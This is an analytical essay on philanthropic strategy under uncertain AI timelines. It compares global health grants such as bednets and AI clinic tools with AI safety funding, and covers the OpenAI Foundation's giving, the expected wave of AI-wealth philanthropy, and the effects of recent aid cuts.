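An invented example compares these grants with bednets, assuming all the options cost the same. One unit of benefit is the good an AI clinic assistant does in a year, and the example discounts later benefits at 4% a year.

- Bednets do two units of good in each of the first two years.
- The clinic assistant works from year 2 through year 6, unless transformative AI replaces it sooner.
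- A more flexible clinic system does the same, but it can switch to better AI, which doubles its yearly benefit once transformative AI arrives.
- Preparation takes five years to complete. It then does three units a year during the first five years after AI arrives, but it lapses after year 20 if nobody renews it.
- Preparation with everyday uses also does half a unit a year before AI arrives. Better clinical trials, for example, help to test ordinary drugs too.

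| Grant | AI arrives after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Clinic assistant | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Flexible clinic system | 6.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Preparation only | 6.8 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Preparation with everyday uses | 6.8 | 10.9 | 4.6 |

The sizes of the benefits are made up, so the useful comparison is along each row. Only bednets are worth the same in all three cases. The clinic assistant loses more than half its value if advanced AI arrives in three years and replaces it immediately, but it would keep its full value of 4.3 if that AI took another ten years to reach the clinics.

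If preparation took seven years instead of five, its value in the three-year case would fall from 6.8 to 2.2, because most of the critical period would already be over. If advanced AI is 30 years away, preparation that has no everyday use is worth nothing. This favors projects a country would want anyway, such as digital identity systems, wider mobile coverage and stronger drug regulators. Coefficient Giving's list includes versions of all three.

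The table applies only if people survive the arrival of advanced AI and some still need the help. In a catastrophe, preparation for health and growth would be worth nothing, but the clinic assistant and the nets would already have done some good.

### Is the model the part that goes out of date?

A grant that trains a specialized medical model in 2026 could look like a waste by 2028, when a general model may do the job better. But the model is often a small part of the cost. At four cents a visit, a clinic that sees 50 patients a day for 300 days a year would pay $600 a year in model fees, compared with Horizon 1000's $50,000 per clinic. If most of that money goes to staff training, devices and connections to patient records, much of it could remain useful after the clinic changes models.

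PROMPTS, a service that sends mothers health advice by text message, has already lasted through several generations of AI. Jacaranda Health has spent ten years building and running it. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that PROMPTS had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November, and that Jacaranda says randomized trials have tested its impact. Jacaranda's staff track simple measures such as how long enrollment takes and what share of messages get through. This monitoring, which mostly covers delivery of the service, caught problems in Ghana.

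### Would companies build the tools anyway?

If a company would have supplied the same clinic assistant from year 4, a donor can take credit only for the assistant's benefits in years 2 and 3. The grant is then worth 1.8 units even if transformative AI is 30 years away, the same as if transformative AI had replaced the assistant after year 3.

Companies are already entering this field. Amazon's cloud business has committed $100 million in computing credits and AI tools to health projects, with Kenyan providers among the participants (Whitehead, 2026, *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*). The medical AI company OpenEvidence is working with Rwanda's national health agency and a nonprofit to adapt its product for poorer countries (Resolve to Save Lives, *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*).

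These examples also support Gates's reply, because companies are giving credits away or working with nonprofits rather than selling to poor clinics at a profit. He warned in July that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries had benefited would deepen health inequality (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). Rethink Priorities' review is more specific. It finds that companies already fund AI for diagnosis fairly well but have little reason to build tools for disease surveillance or for frontline health workers in poor countries. Donors probably add more in those areas, and in adapting existing products to poor countries. Horizon 1000 is closer to this kind of work than another program for reading X-rays would be.

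### When delivery is the bottleneck

Better advice does little for a patient who cannot get treatment. In the Penda trial, clinicians in both groups newly diagnosed 285 people with high blood pressure, but only about one in five of those patients started treatment. They also identified roughly 3,000 people as at risk of diabetes, of whom 5–6% got a test. AI made no clear difference to either rate, even in these relatively well-run city clinics.

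Poor records and incompatible computer systems are further obstacles. The health organizations Living Goods and CARE want governments to fix data quality, common standards, oversight and funding before trying to spread AI among community health workers, according to *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026). Suzman told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

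That is a good reason to spend less on software and more on staff, medicine and records, but it does not entirely count against AI tools. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in LMICs are among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions about their care would have helped some of those patients more than a new clinic.

Slow delivery also makes clinic tools less likely to become obsolete quickly if advanced AI arrives early. If hospitals need years to connect their records and train their staff, a far better AI will face the same delays, and the older tool will stay useful for longer. A funder that expects today's AI to reach rural clinics slowly should also expect transformative AI to take time to replace it there, unless the funder expects the new AI to remove the obstacles itself.

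### Why AI tools are a weak hedge

If a funder puts most of its money into AI safety and transformative AI turns out to be 30 years away, much of the safety work may have been premature. The clinic assistant and bednets would both still have done their full amount of good (4.3 units for the clinic assistant), but the evidence for bednets is much stronger.

If most of the money is in slow programs such as schooling, an arrival of advanced AI in three years would make those programs less valuable. It would also replace the clinic assistant, so the two grants would lose value together. The flexible clinic system and quick preparation are better hedges in this case because early AI makes them valuable. None of these grants protects a funder against an AI disaster.

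Some of this work also depends on how AI companies fare financially. Horizon 1000 relies partly on OpenAI's technology, and Amazon is paying in credits for its own services. If AI companies lost much of their value, they might give less at the same time as donors who own AI shares became poorer. Open language data and patient records that any model can read would remain more useful, because a clinic could keep using them with whichever AI it could afford.

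## What have newer and smaller funders done?

The richest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. By comparison, the Gates Foundation's endowment and Bill Gates's own fortune totaled $184 billion in May 2025.

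The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little of this so far. It began 2025 with about $14 million and gained access to substantial wealth only when OpenAI restructured in October. That December it gave $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). In March 2026, board chair Bret Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese summary of the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

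### How the OpenAI Foundation divides its money

The foundation's main promise is $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. Newsday reported that it made the promise in October 2025 without a time frame. The foundation has not announced how much will go to each purpose, though its 2026 announcements give a partial picture.

| Program | Amount announced | What it pays for |
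|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | $100 million (April) | AI for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| Economic futures | $250 million to start (May) | Preparing for AI's effects on jobs and incomes |
| AI resilience | over $130 million (June) | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Communities | $50 million (October) | 163 US nonprofits |

These amounts add up to about half of the $1 billion. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba, 2026) reports the largest, which goes to neither health nor safety. The smallest goes to local services, arts groups and journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

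OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience program. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he argues that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but have only years to do the same for AI. He gives no date for transformative AI, and much of what he wants to fund would be useful on any timeline. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects people against ordinary flu as well as engineered viruses. Research on controlling AI models is closer to a short-timeline bet. Zaremba says OpenAI's early team believed that a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now considers only one part of the problem.

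The health program also mixes fast and slow work. Mapping how Alzheimer's develops could take many years to help a patient, while finding a new use for an approved drug might take far fewer. Its head, Jacob Trefethen, oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving.

The foundation has a conflict of interest in its model safety work. It plans to support independent testing of AI models, but it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, whose models those testers may examine. Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board.

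### Is it too slow?

At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. The 5% legal minimum would be more than $8 billion a year, but it applies only to private foundations, and the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity. Even the Dickens rule for spreading gifts, with a median of 20 years until transformative AI, implies giving 12%, or $20 billion, in the first year. The foundation is giving about 0.6% of its assets a year, which is strange for an organization whose mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

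One critic on a forum proposed that the foundation give $10 billion this year and double its giving in each of the next three years. The total would be $150 billion, which the foundation could afford even if OpenAI's shares never rose again. The critic thought GiveWell and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, could together take $2–3 billion right away.

Another participant replied that nobody can give away $25 billion well at short notice. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving needed years of trial and error to reach their current size. A new foundation may not be able to tell good advisers from bad ones, and sums this large attract fraud, especially in AI safety, where results are hard to check. The critic answered that the foundation can hire people with track records, as it did with Trefethen, and that tolerating some waste is better than waiting.

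The critic is more convincing about the first $2–3 billion, as Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell shows. But the OpenAI Foundation would have to want to fund global health in general, and nearly all its programs so far concern AI. The $10 billion plan is much harder to defend, because OpenAI was still private for most of the year, which made its shares harder to sell. In August the foundation also called its team "still small" and was looking for a head of grant operations.

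### How large is the coming wave?

The OpenAI Foundation is also the largest part of an expected surge in giving by people and institutions that AI companies have made rich. The best-known estimate comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay published in May by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She added up three pools:

- The OpenAI Foundation has 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that is about $220 billion.
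- If Anthropic's seven co-founders own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, their promise to give away 80% is worth about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have put shares into charitable accounts under a generous matching program. Ransohoff counts $60 billion, scaling up cautiously from an estimate of $20–40 billion made when the company was worth $350 billion.

The total is $370 billion. If the donors give 10% of it each year, they will add $37 billion to American philanthropy, which is now about $600 billion a year. If both companies double in value and donors give 15%, she estimates that they will add roughly $100 billion a year.

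Alexander Berger broadly accepted these numbers at a July event with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger compared $40 billion a year with the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, which were about the same size. But he warned that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single number can show.

Reich thought the estimate could be far too high. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich people who gave tended to give only 1–1.5% a year. The table applies several rates to Ransohoff's pools.

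| Assumption | Assets | Share given each year | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations double and donors hurry | $740 billion | 15% | $111 billion |
| Ransohoff's main estimate | $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| The legal minimum for private foundations | $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion |
| Reich's upper figure for earlier wealthy donors | $370 billion | 1.5% | $5.6 billion |
| Valuations fall 80%, legal minimum | $74 billion | 5% | $3.7 billion |

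The highest figure is 30 times the lowest. Reich's rate is probably too low for this money, because it describes giving out of private wealth, and much of the $370 billion already belongs to charities. The OpenAI Foundation's record is a better reason to doubt Ransohoff's main estimate. Her 10% rate implies that the foundation gives $22 billion a year. If it keeps giving $1 billion a year and the Anthropic donors give 10%, the total would be $16 billion, less than half of her estimate.

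Much of the employees' money sits in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors the full tax deduction at once but set no deadline for choosing charities. These funds appear to pay out 15–20% a year on average, according to industry figures, which supports Ransohoff's 10%. Reich objects that the average hides donors who leave the money untouched for a lifetime, and that the firms managing the accounts earn fees for as long as it stays there.

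Donors who expect AGI to bring abundance soon have the same reason to hurry as Coefficient Giving's health program does. Reich wants to see whether they have "the courage of their convictions".

Donors may also have to wait before they can sell their shares. Founders and employees usually have to hold theirs for a period after a company goes public, often about six months. If Anthropic's terms are typical, most of its donors will not be able to sell until around the middle of 2027. Donors may also give less than they promise. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not rely on Ransohoff's numbers given the record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. In Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a philanthropy adviser writes of hearing similar excitement every five years or so and expects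 this wave to change less than people think. Fairless (2026), who leans toward the skeptics in *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, still concedes that this year's growth makes it hard to believe in business as usual.

### Getting ready to spend it

Coefficient Giving has responded that the new money will still be small compared with the problems it could help solve. In September, it offered to seed health and development funds that are meant to help spend this money. It expects to make at least ten early grants and at least three larger ones, according to its *Request for Proposals*. If all 13 funds each reached $100 million over three to five years, they could absorb $260–430 million a year, or about 1% of Ransohoff's $37 billion.

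The models for these funds each have a narrow focus. One works on lead poisoning, another on a vaccine against strep A, and a third, run by Renaissance Philanthropy, on helping skilled people use existing immigration routes. In September Coefficient Giving also launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which health programs to keep as aid falls. None of these depends on a view about AI, but the vaccine is a long-timeline bet, while governments that have just lost aid need help now.

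Coefficient Giving also backs groups that persuade people to give to cost-effective charities. These groups moved about $300 million in 2025, and the program that funds them has nearly three times as much to spend this year as in earlier years. It is considering working with the companies that run donor-advised funds, so that donors see good options when they choose where to give.

Pooled funds may suit the new donors. In Reich's experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, within their lifetimes and with few staff, but can usually have only two of the three. Giving through a fund that already has staff is one way to avoid this trade-off. But Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organizations like his. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said he had "basically no idea"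 how large Coefficient Giving would become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

### Does the field as a whole end up diversified?

A field can be diversified even if every funder in it specializes. GiveWell and a lead poisoning fund can both ignore AI safety if others fund it. Coefficient Giving diversifies within its own budget, across AI, health and animals. The OpenAI Foundation funds several causes too, but nearly all its programs are about using AI or adapting to its effects, so it is less diversified than its list of programs suggests.

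Global health still receives far more money than AI safety and biosecurity. The Gates Foundation is spending $9 billion this year, mostly on health, and Coefficient Giving has committed another $1 billion through GiveWell. Coefficient Giving has also committed roughly $1.15 billion to AI safety and biosecurity, and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants add at least $130 million. AI safety and biosecurity get about 11% of these funders' combined $11.3 billion. These figures exclude government spending on health and AI companies' spending on safety.

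The new donors could change the balance quickly. If they gave $37 billion a year and a quarter of it went to AI safety and biosecurity, that quarter would be about seven times what these funders commit now. Berger expects AI safety to see historically large increases. Nobody coordinates the total, so the balance will depend on which causes a few thousand newly rich people care about.

Having several large funders also protects against bad judgment, since separate organizations can make different mistakes. They protect less when they share people and ideas. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation choose some of the same issues and compare notes. Trefethen also moved from one organization to the other.

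### Many causes, one source of money

Having funders who decide independently does not help much if they all lose their money at once. Suppose ten funders each give $1 billion a year, and each has a 10% chance of losing 80% of its money. Expected giving is $9.2 billion a year whether or not their losses are correlated. But the chance that total giving falls by more than half is about one in 100,000 if the losses are independent, and one in ten if all ten funders own the same shares.

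The real funders are closer to the second case. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI equity, the Anthropic donors hold Anthropic equity, and GiveWell now relies heavily on Good Ventures, which may also have large exposure to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so one might gain from the other's troubles, but a general loss of faith in AI would hurt both. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat at about $50 billion from September to November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

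The shared exposure is worst for long-timeline bets. AI shares would probably fall furthest if progress stalled and transformative AI looked decades away. Donors would then have the least money to give to vaccines and schooling, just when that work would be most valuable.

Selling some shares early would reduce the risk. The OpenAI Foundation could cover its whole $25 billion promise by selling about 15% of its stake at the end-of-2025 valuation, if it could find buyers at that price. It would give up further gains on those shares if OpenAI kept growing, but it could pay for a ten-year Alzheimer's program even if AI disappointed.

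## Is it a mistake to move money away from global health because of AI?

Philanthropic funders have mostly not moved money from global health to AI so far. Funding for global health has fallen sharply since 2024, but governments made the cuts, and the largest philanthropic funders of health are giving more. Critics worry that funders will let people die now to guard against an AI disaster that may never come. Their objections still matter because AI budgets are growing quickly, and a funder could yet decide to pay for them out of its health budget.

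### Has the money moved?

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that outside funding for health in poorer countries fell by 12% in 2025, to its lowest level since 2012, and by another 5% in 2026 (Think Global Health, *The State of Global Health Funding*, 2026). The United Kingdom made the largest cut in 2026 ($891 million, or 37%), followed by the United States ($668 million, or 8%). The Gates Foundation gave $249 million more than in 2025. The extra $825 million that Coefficient Giving committed to GiveWell's recommendations in July nearly matches the British cut, although some of it will pay for work in later years.

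GiveWell's recommendations received the same amount from Coefficient Giving in 2024 and 2025, but their share of the budget fell because the budget grew. No clinic loses funding because of the smaller share, though someone could still object that the new money should have gone to health.

The closest example of a funder moving money away from global health because of AI is Open Philanthropy's 2023 decision to cut GiveWell's allocation to $100 million a year while it reconsidered how much to spend on catastrophic risks. Over 2024 and 2025, GiveWell's programs received $500 million less than they would have at the 2022 level. At GiveWell's recent average of about $5,000 per life saved, that money could have saved around 100,000 lives. AI can explain only part of the cut, because Open Philanthropy also had less money by then. But even if AI accounted for only a tenth of the cut, that share could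 have saved around 10,000 lives.

Smaller donors are harder to track. GiveWell's other supporters gave less in 2024 than it had projected, but that does not show that they moved their money to AI. No large funder appears to have closed a health program and given AI as the reason.

### How much more is a health dollar worth after the aid cuts?

In GiveWell's 2025 webinar *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld said the US government had been giving about $12 billion a year in health aid and that roughly half of it could disappear. If that happens, many good programs will need a new donor, which makes this a bad time to leave global health.

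Cuts to global health aid are large on every measure, though the measures differ. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that wealthy governments' direct aid for health will fall by 29–46%, or $5–8 billion, between 2024 and 2026. IHME's figures show a combined fall of only about 16% over two years, partly because they also include foundations and development banks, some of which gave more. Donor governments' HIV funding fell by 25% in 2025, to $6.2 billion, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). Their family planning funding fell by 43%, to $775 million, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025* (2026). Since 2024, governments of low-income countries have raised their own health spending per person by an average of 8% a year, but total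 health spending per person in those countries has still fallen by 3% a year.

Nobody knows how many people have died because of the US cuts. Kenny and Sandefur (Center for Global Development, 2025) multiplied the dollars cut by an estimate of the lives each dollar saves, and got 500,000 to 1 million deaths for the 2025 fiscal year. Health cuts account for about 255,000 deaths if they compare spending with 2023 and 900,000 if they compare it with 2024. They assume that no other donor or government filled the gap, and they call all such estimates guesswork until better data appear.

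Forecasts for the rest of the decade are much higher. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, projected 14 million extra deaths by 2030 from cuts to USAID, the US aid agency. According to *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, that figure assumes that nearly all of the agency's programs would be dismantled. The United States still gives nearly $8 billion a year for health, so the assumption was probably too pessimistic. A later study of 93 countries projected 9.4 million extra deaths if all donors' aid fell by 11% a year. Its highest projection was 23 million, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*.

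There is less direct evidence. Kenny and Sandefur cite reports of rising deaths from malaria in northern Cameroon and from malnutrition in northern Nigeria and Somalia. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Elon Musk have said that nobody has linked any deaths to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children who died and whose parents say losing US-funded medical services played a role.

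Bill Gates wrote in January that deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first rise this century, and he blamed falling aid (quoted by Pringle). But UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 4.9 million. The two estimates for 2024 differ by more than the increase Gates describes, so the increase is weak evidence by itself. The aid cuts have very probably killed many people, but a funder cannot yet reliably estimate how many.

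Cuts to health aid raise the value of an additional dollar, but by a smaller percentage than the cuts themselves. If Open Philanthropy's old diminishing-returns curve for GiveWell's grants (η of 0.375) applied to all health aid, IHME's 16% fall would make the last dollar about 7% more valuable, and a 46% fall, the deepest in the OECD's range, would make it about 26% more valuable. By comparison, doubling the probability of short AI timelines doubles the expected value of a grant that is useful only if timelines are short.

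That calculation assumes that governments cut their least useful programs first. This may be roughly true for malaria, since GiveWell (2025) judged in a December podcast that governments and their partners had protected the most valuable malaria work fairly well. But in HIV, the US government signaled for political reasons that it would give less priority to sex workers and men who have sex with men, who are among the people at highest risk. A donor who can reach these groups may do far more good than the average suggests.

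In 2025, GiveWell made about $350 million in grants, including nearly $50 million in direct response to US funding cuts. A few hundred thousand dollars for planning kept malaria prevention campaigns in six countries on schedule until US money returned. But GiveWell paused its review of mosquito net campaigns that might have reached 2 million young children to prepare for larger funding gaps. Many of those gaps never appeared, and the pause delayed the campaigns.

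Coefficient Giving has committed about $1.15 billion to AI safety and biosecurity this year. If it had given all of that to health instead, it would have replaced only 14–23% of the $5–8 billion that the OECD expects health aid to lose.

### Are the forecasts too weak to act on?

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* draws on Phil Tetlock's forecasting research, which found that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field and that accuracy falls quickly as forecasts look further ahead. On this view, forecasts beyond about ten years are almost useless for policy, and a funder should not accept guaranteed losses because of them.

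In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Timelines that rely on AI automating its own research could therefore be too short.

The best reply is Todd's finding that most forecasters have recently been wrong in the other direction. Many forecasts of advanced AI also now fall within the next ten years, a period to which Tetlock's warning applies less strongly. A funder that leaves its budget unchanged is also relying on a forecast that AI will not arrive soon enough to matter.

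Health funders also act on poor forecasts. The OECD expected total aid to fall by 9–17% in 2025, but it fell by about 23%. IHME, by contrast, overestimated that year's fall in health funding. Its first estimate was 21%, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025), but it later reduced the figure to 12%. GiveWell had to decide which campaigns to protect before anyone knew how large the cuts were.

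One commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that the effective altruism movement has only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year for AI, which seems a reasonable amount to stake on something so important that few others work on. This argument is weaker now that Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit over $1 billion in a year.

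A rough calculation suggests that, in the case for AI safety, the effect of a grant on risk is more uncertain than the date AI will arrive. At GiveWell's estimate of $4,100 per death averted, $10 million of bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo prevents about 2,400 deaths. To prevent as many deaths on average, $10 million of safety work would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by about 3 in 10 million. If the work helps only when AI arrives within ten years, and there is a 50% chance of that, it would have to reduce the risk in that case by 6 in 10 million. If there is only a 5% chance, the required reduction is 6 in a million. These reductions seem small, but nobody can measure whether a grant achieves either one.

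### Can funders tell whether AI work helps?

Weak feedback is a more serious objection to moving the money than bad forecasts are. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that estimates for work on extinction risks depend mostly on speculative assumptions, because funders rarely get results that could correct them. An AI safety funder cannot count disasters that did not happen the way a malaria program can count cases, and may not even know whether a grant helps or does harm.

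Funders get some feedback on AI grants. Researchers can test whether a training method stops a model from deceiving its users, and a security team can hire people to try to steal a model. These tests show whether a project achieved its immediate aim, though that aim might be irrelevant to the systems that matter. The number of researchers a program trained is weaker evidence, because it measures only activity.

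Global health funders can also struggle to tell whether their work is succeeding, and the aid cuts have made this harder. USAID paid for many of the systems that record HIV tests and treatments. *World AIDS Day*, a December 2026 article in Think Global Health, reports that the United States has again failed to release HIV data, so nobody can judge whether its spending still saves lives as intended. Vaccine research can also take many years to show whether a vaccine will work.

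Weak feedback is therefore a good reason to lower estimates of what AI grants achieve and to prefer projects whose failure would be detectable. A funder who thinks nine out of ten safety grants accomplish nothing should require ten times as much impact from the one that works, which in the example above is still only a 3-in-a-million reduction in risk for $10 million. But a low target does not show that a grant will reach it, and a funder who cannot explain how a particular grant would do so has a good reason to buy bed nets instead.

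### Will the benefits reach the poorest slowly?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

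Both arguments probably apply more strongly in poor countries, though neither is specifically about them. HIV prevention drugs are an example. The usual drug is a daily pill that works well if people take it. Clinicians in Malawi told GiveWell's staff that many patients lived far from a clinic, had to return every month for more pills and faced stigma for being seen there. A newer drug, lenacapavir, needs one injection every six months and prevents over 90% of infections. It became available just as governments were cutting the aid that could have paid to deliver it.

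The same example shows how a better product can remove some of the delay. Lenacapavir cuts a patient's clinic visits from twelve a year to two. AI might help design more drugs that are easy to deliver, but somebody would still have to buy them and get them to patients.

AI may be slow to reach the poorest people, which is a strong objection to one argument for moving money away from global health, that AI will soon make health aid unnecessary. The longer AI takes to reach them, the more children bed nets can save in the meantime.

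The objection is much weaker against funding AI safety, because harm can spread faster than benefits. An engineered virus could reach a village long before an AI-designed drug does. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that slow change in the job market is not what matters most. A funder could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about clinics and still worry that an AI system might help somebody build a weapon next year.

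Kapoor and colleagues also favor a broad set of defenses against AI's risks, and they call resilience the most neglected. Some of that work is also health work. According to the OECD, low-income countries spend less than a thirtieth as much per person on pandemic preparedness as advanced economies do, and outside sources provide almost 80% of the money. Uganda is fighting an Ebola outbreak this year while its health aid is projected to fall by more than half. Funding disease surveillance there would help against both this outbreak and a future engineered virus.

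### Do people alive today have a stronger claim?

A moral argument supports Mark Suzman's remark that the Gates Foundation addresses "today's problems, not tomorrow's." A parent whose child dies of malaria could reasonably complain to a donor who had moved money from bed nets to AI. It is harder to name anyone who could make a similar complaint about a 3-in-10-million change in the risk of disaster. In his annual letter, Bill Gates argued that the golden rule applies to wealthy philanthropists as well as to countries that give aid.

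Most of the people an AI disaster might kill are also alive today, including children who sleep under bed nets. By GiveWell's figures for its largest grant, about 1,400 nets avert one death. Almost every family that receives a net therefore gets a small reduction in risk, which is also what AI safety work tries to provide.

A campaign of 92 million nets, taken as a whole, will almost certainly save thousands of people, while a $10 million safety grant will most likely change nothing and has a tiny chance of mattering enormously. A funder has reason to prefer the near-certainty if it gives extra weight to reliable rescue or to the people who are worst off, but not if it cares only about the average outcome. Giving that extra weight supports keeping a minimum amount for global health, whatever happens to AI timelines. It does not support a fixed share of the budget, since a funder can double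 its AI spending without spending less on nets.

### The choice between quick and slow health programs

Short timelines can also increase giving to global health. *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines* was posted in February 2025 by a biologist who works on cures for chronic lung diseases and has pledged to donate to charity. If superintelligence comes soon, the biologist expects either to be unable to help anyone in 2040, because it went badly, or to find few people who still need help, because it went well. Both outcomes favor giving to health now. They also make the biologist's own field look worse, because a cure that takes 15 years to develop may arrive too late to matter.

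Some of the conflict is therefore between health programs, not between health and AI. The aid cuts make this conflict more pressing because they stopped work with quick benefits and work with slower ones at the same time, often within a single grant. Meika Ball, a researcher at GiveWell, said that a US grant for HIV medicine might also train health workers, improve laboratories and support information systems that serve other patients. A donor with limited money may have to choose which part to replace.

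Suppose a dollar spent on medicine does one unit of good this year, while a dollar spent on a laboratory does 0.2 units a year for 15 years. Over those 15 years, the laboratory does three times as much good. If transformative AI makes the laboratory obsolete after three years, the dollar spent on it does only 0.6 units, and medicine is the better choice. The two are equal if the laboratory is useful for five years. A funder that expects transformative AI within five years might therefore buy only medicine. Its health budget would stay the same, but patients in the 2030s would not have the laboratory.

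GiveWell has started to study this slower kind of work since the cuts. Some of it is worth funding even on short timelines because quick programs depend on it. For example, when the cuts disrupted the systems that track HIV tests and treatment, GiveWell had trouble finding where patients had lost care, which made it harder to fund the medicine they needed that year.

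## Do funders still give too little weight to AI arriving soon?

The opposite criticism is that funders still act as if transformative AI were decades away. This is much truer of some funders than of others, and the largest funder of AI safety has accepted part of the criticism.

### How small is AI safety funding?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, estimates how much 13 funders give to AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

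| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | $138 million |

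The estimates come from public grant lists, job advertisements and private messages, and many are best guesses. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is among the least certain, because by November the foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it announced in June. Some money is counted twice, because a few of the smaller funders pass on grants from the larger ones. The 2026 total drops to about $1.7 billion if the OpenAI Foundation is counted only for the $130 million it announced and two funders that partly pass on other people's money are left out. The estimates exclude safety spending by governments and AI companies.

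Americans give about $617 billion a year to charity, according to *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum post that models future funding. AI safety receives about 0.3% of that amount, and an even smaller share of philanthropy worldwide. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

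AI safety's small share of giving does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. Much of the $617 billion goes to religious groups, schools and local services, whose donors never compared them with AI safety. The right share depends on how much good the next dollar would do, and if the field had no good projects left, even 0.3% would be too much. Total AI safety funding has also more than tripled in a year.

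A bigger worry is that much of the future money will arrive too late if the shortest forecasts are right. *AI safety philanthropic capital* projects $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, almost four times this year's total. But the projection depends on the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and the money available from them doesn't jump until 2028.

### Were funders slow to respond?

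In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, accuses Open Philanthropy of letting badly mistaken forecasts determine its funding. He writes that as late as 2020, the organization's thinking centered on a report by Ajeya Cotra whose median forecast put AI's arrival about 30 years away. He recalls its staff telling him that his institute, MIRI, should address views like hers if it wanted funding. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a much higher estimate of the danger had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out.

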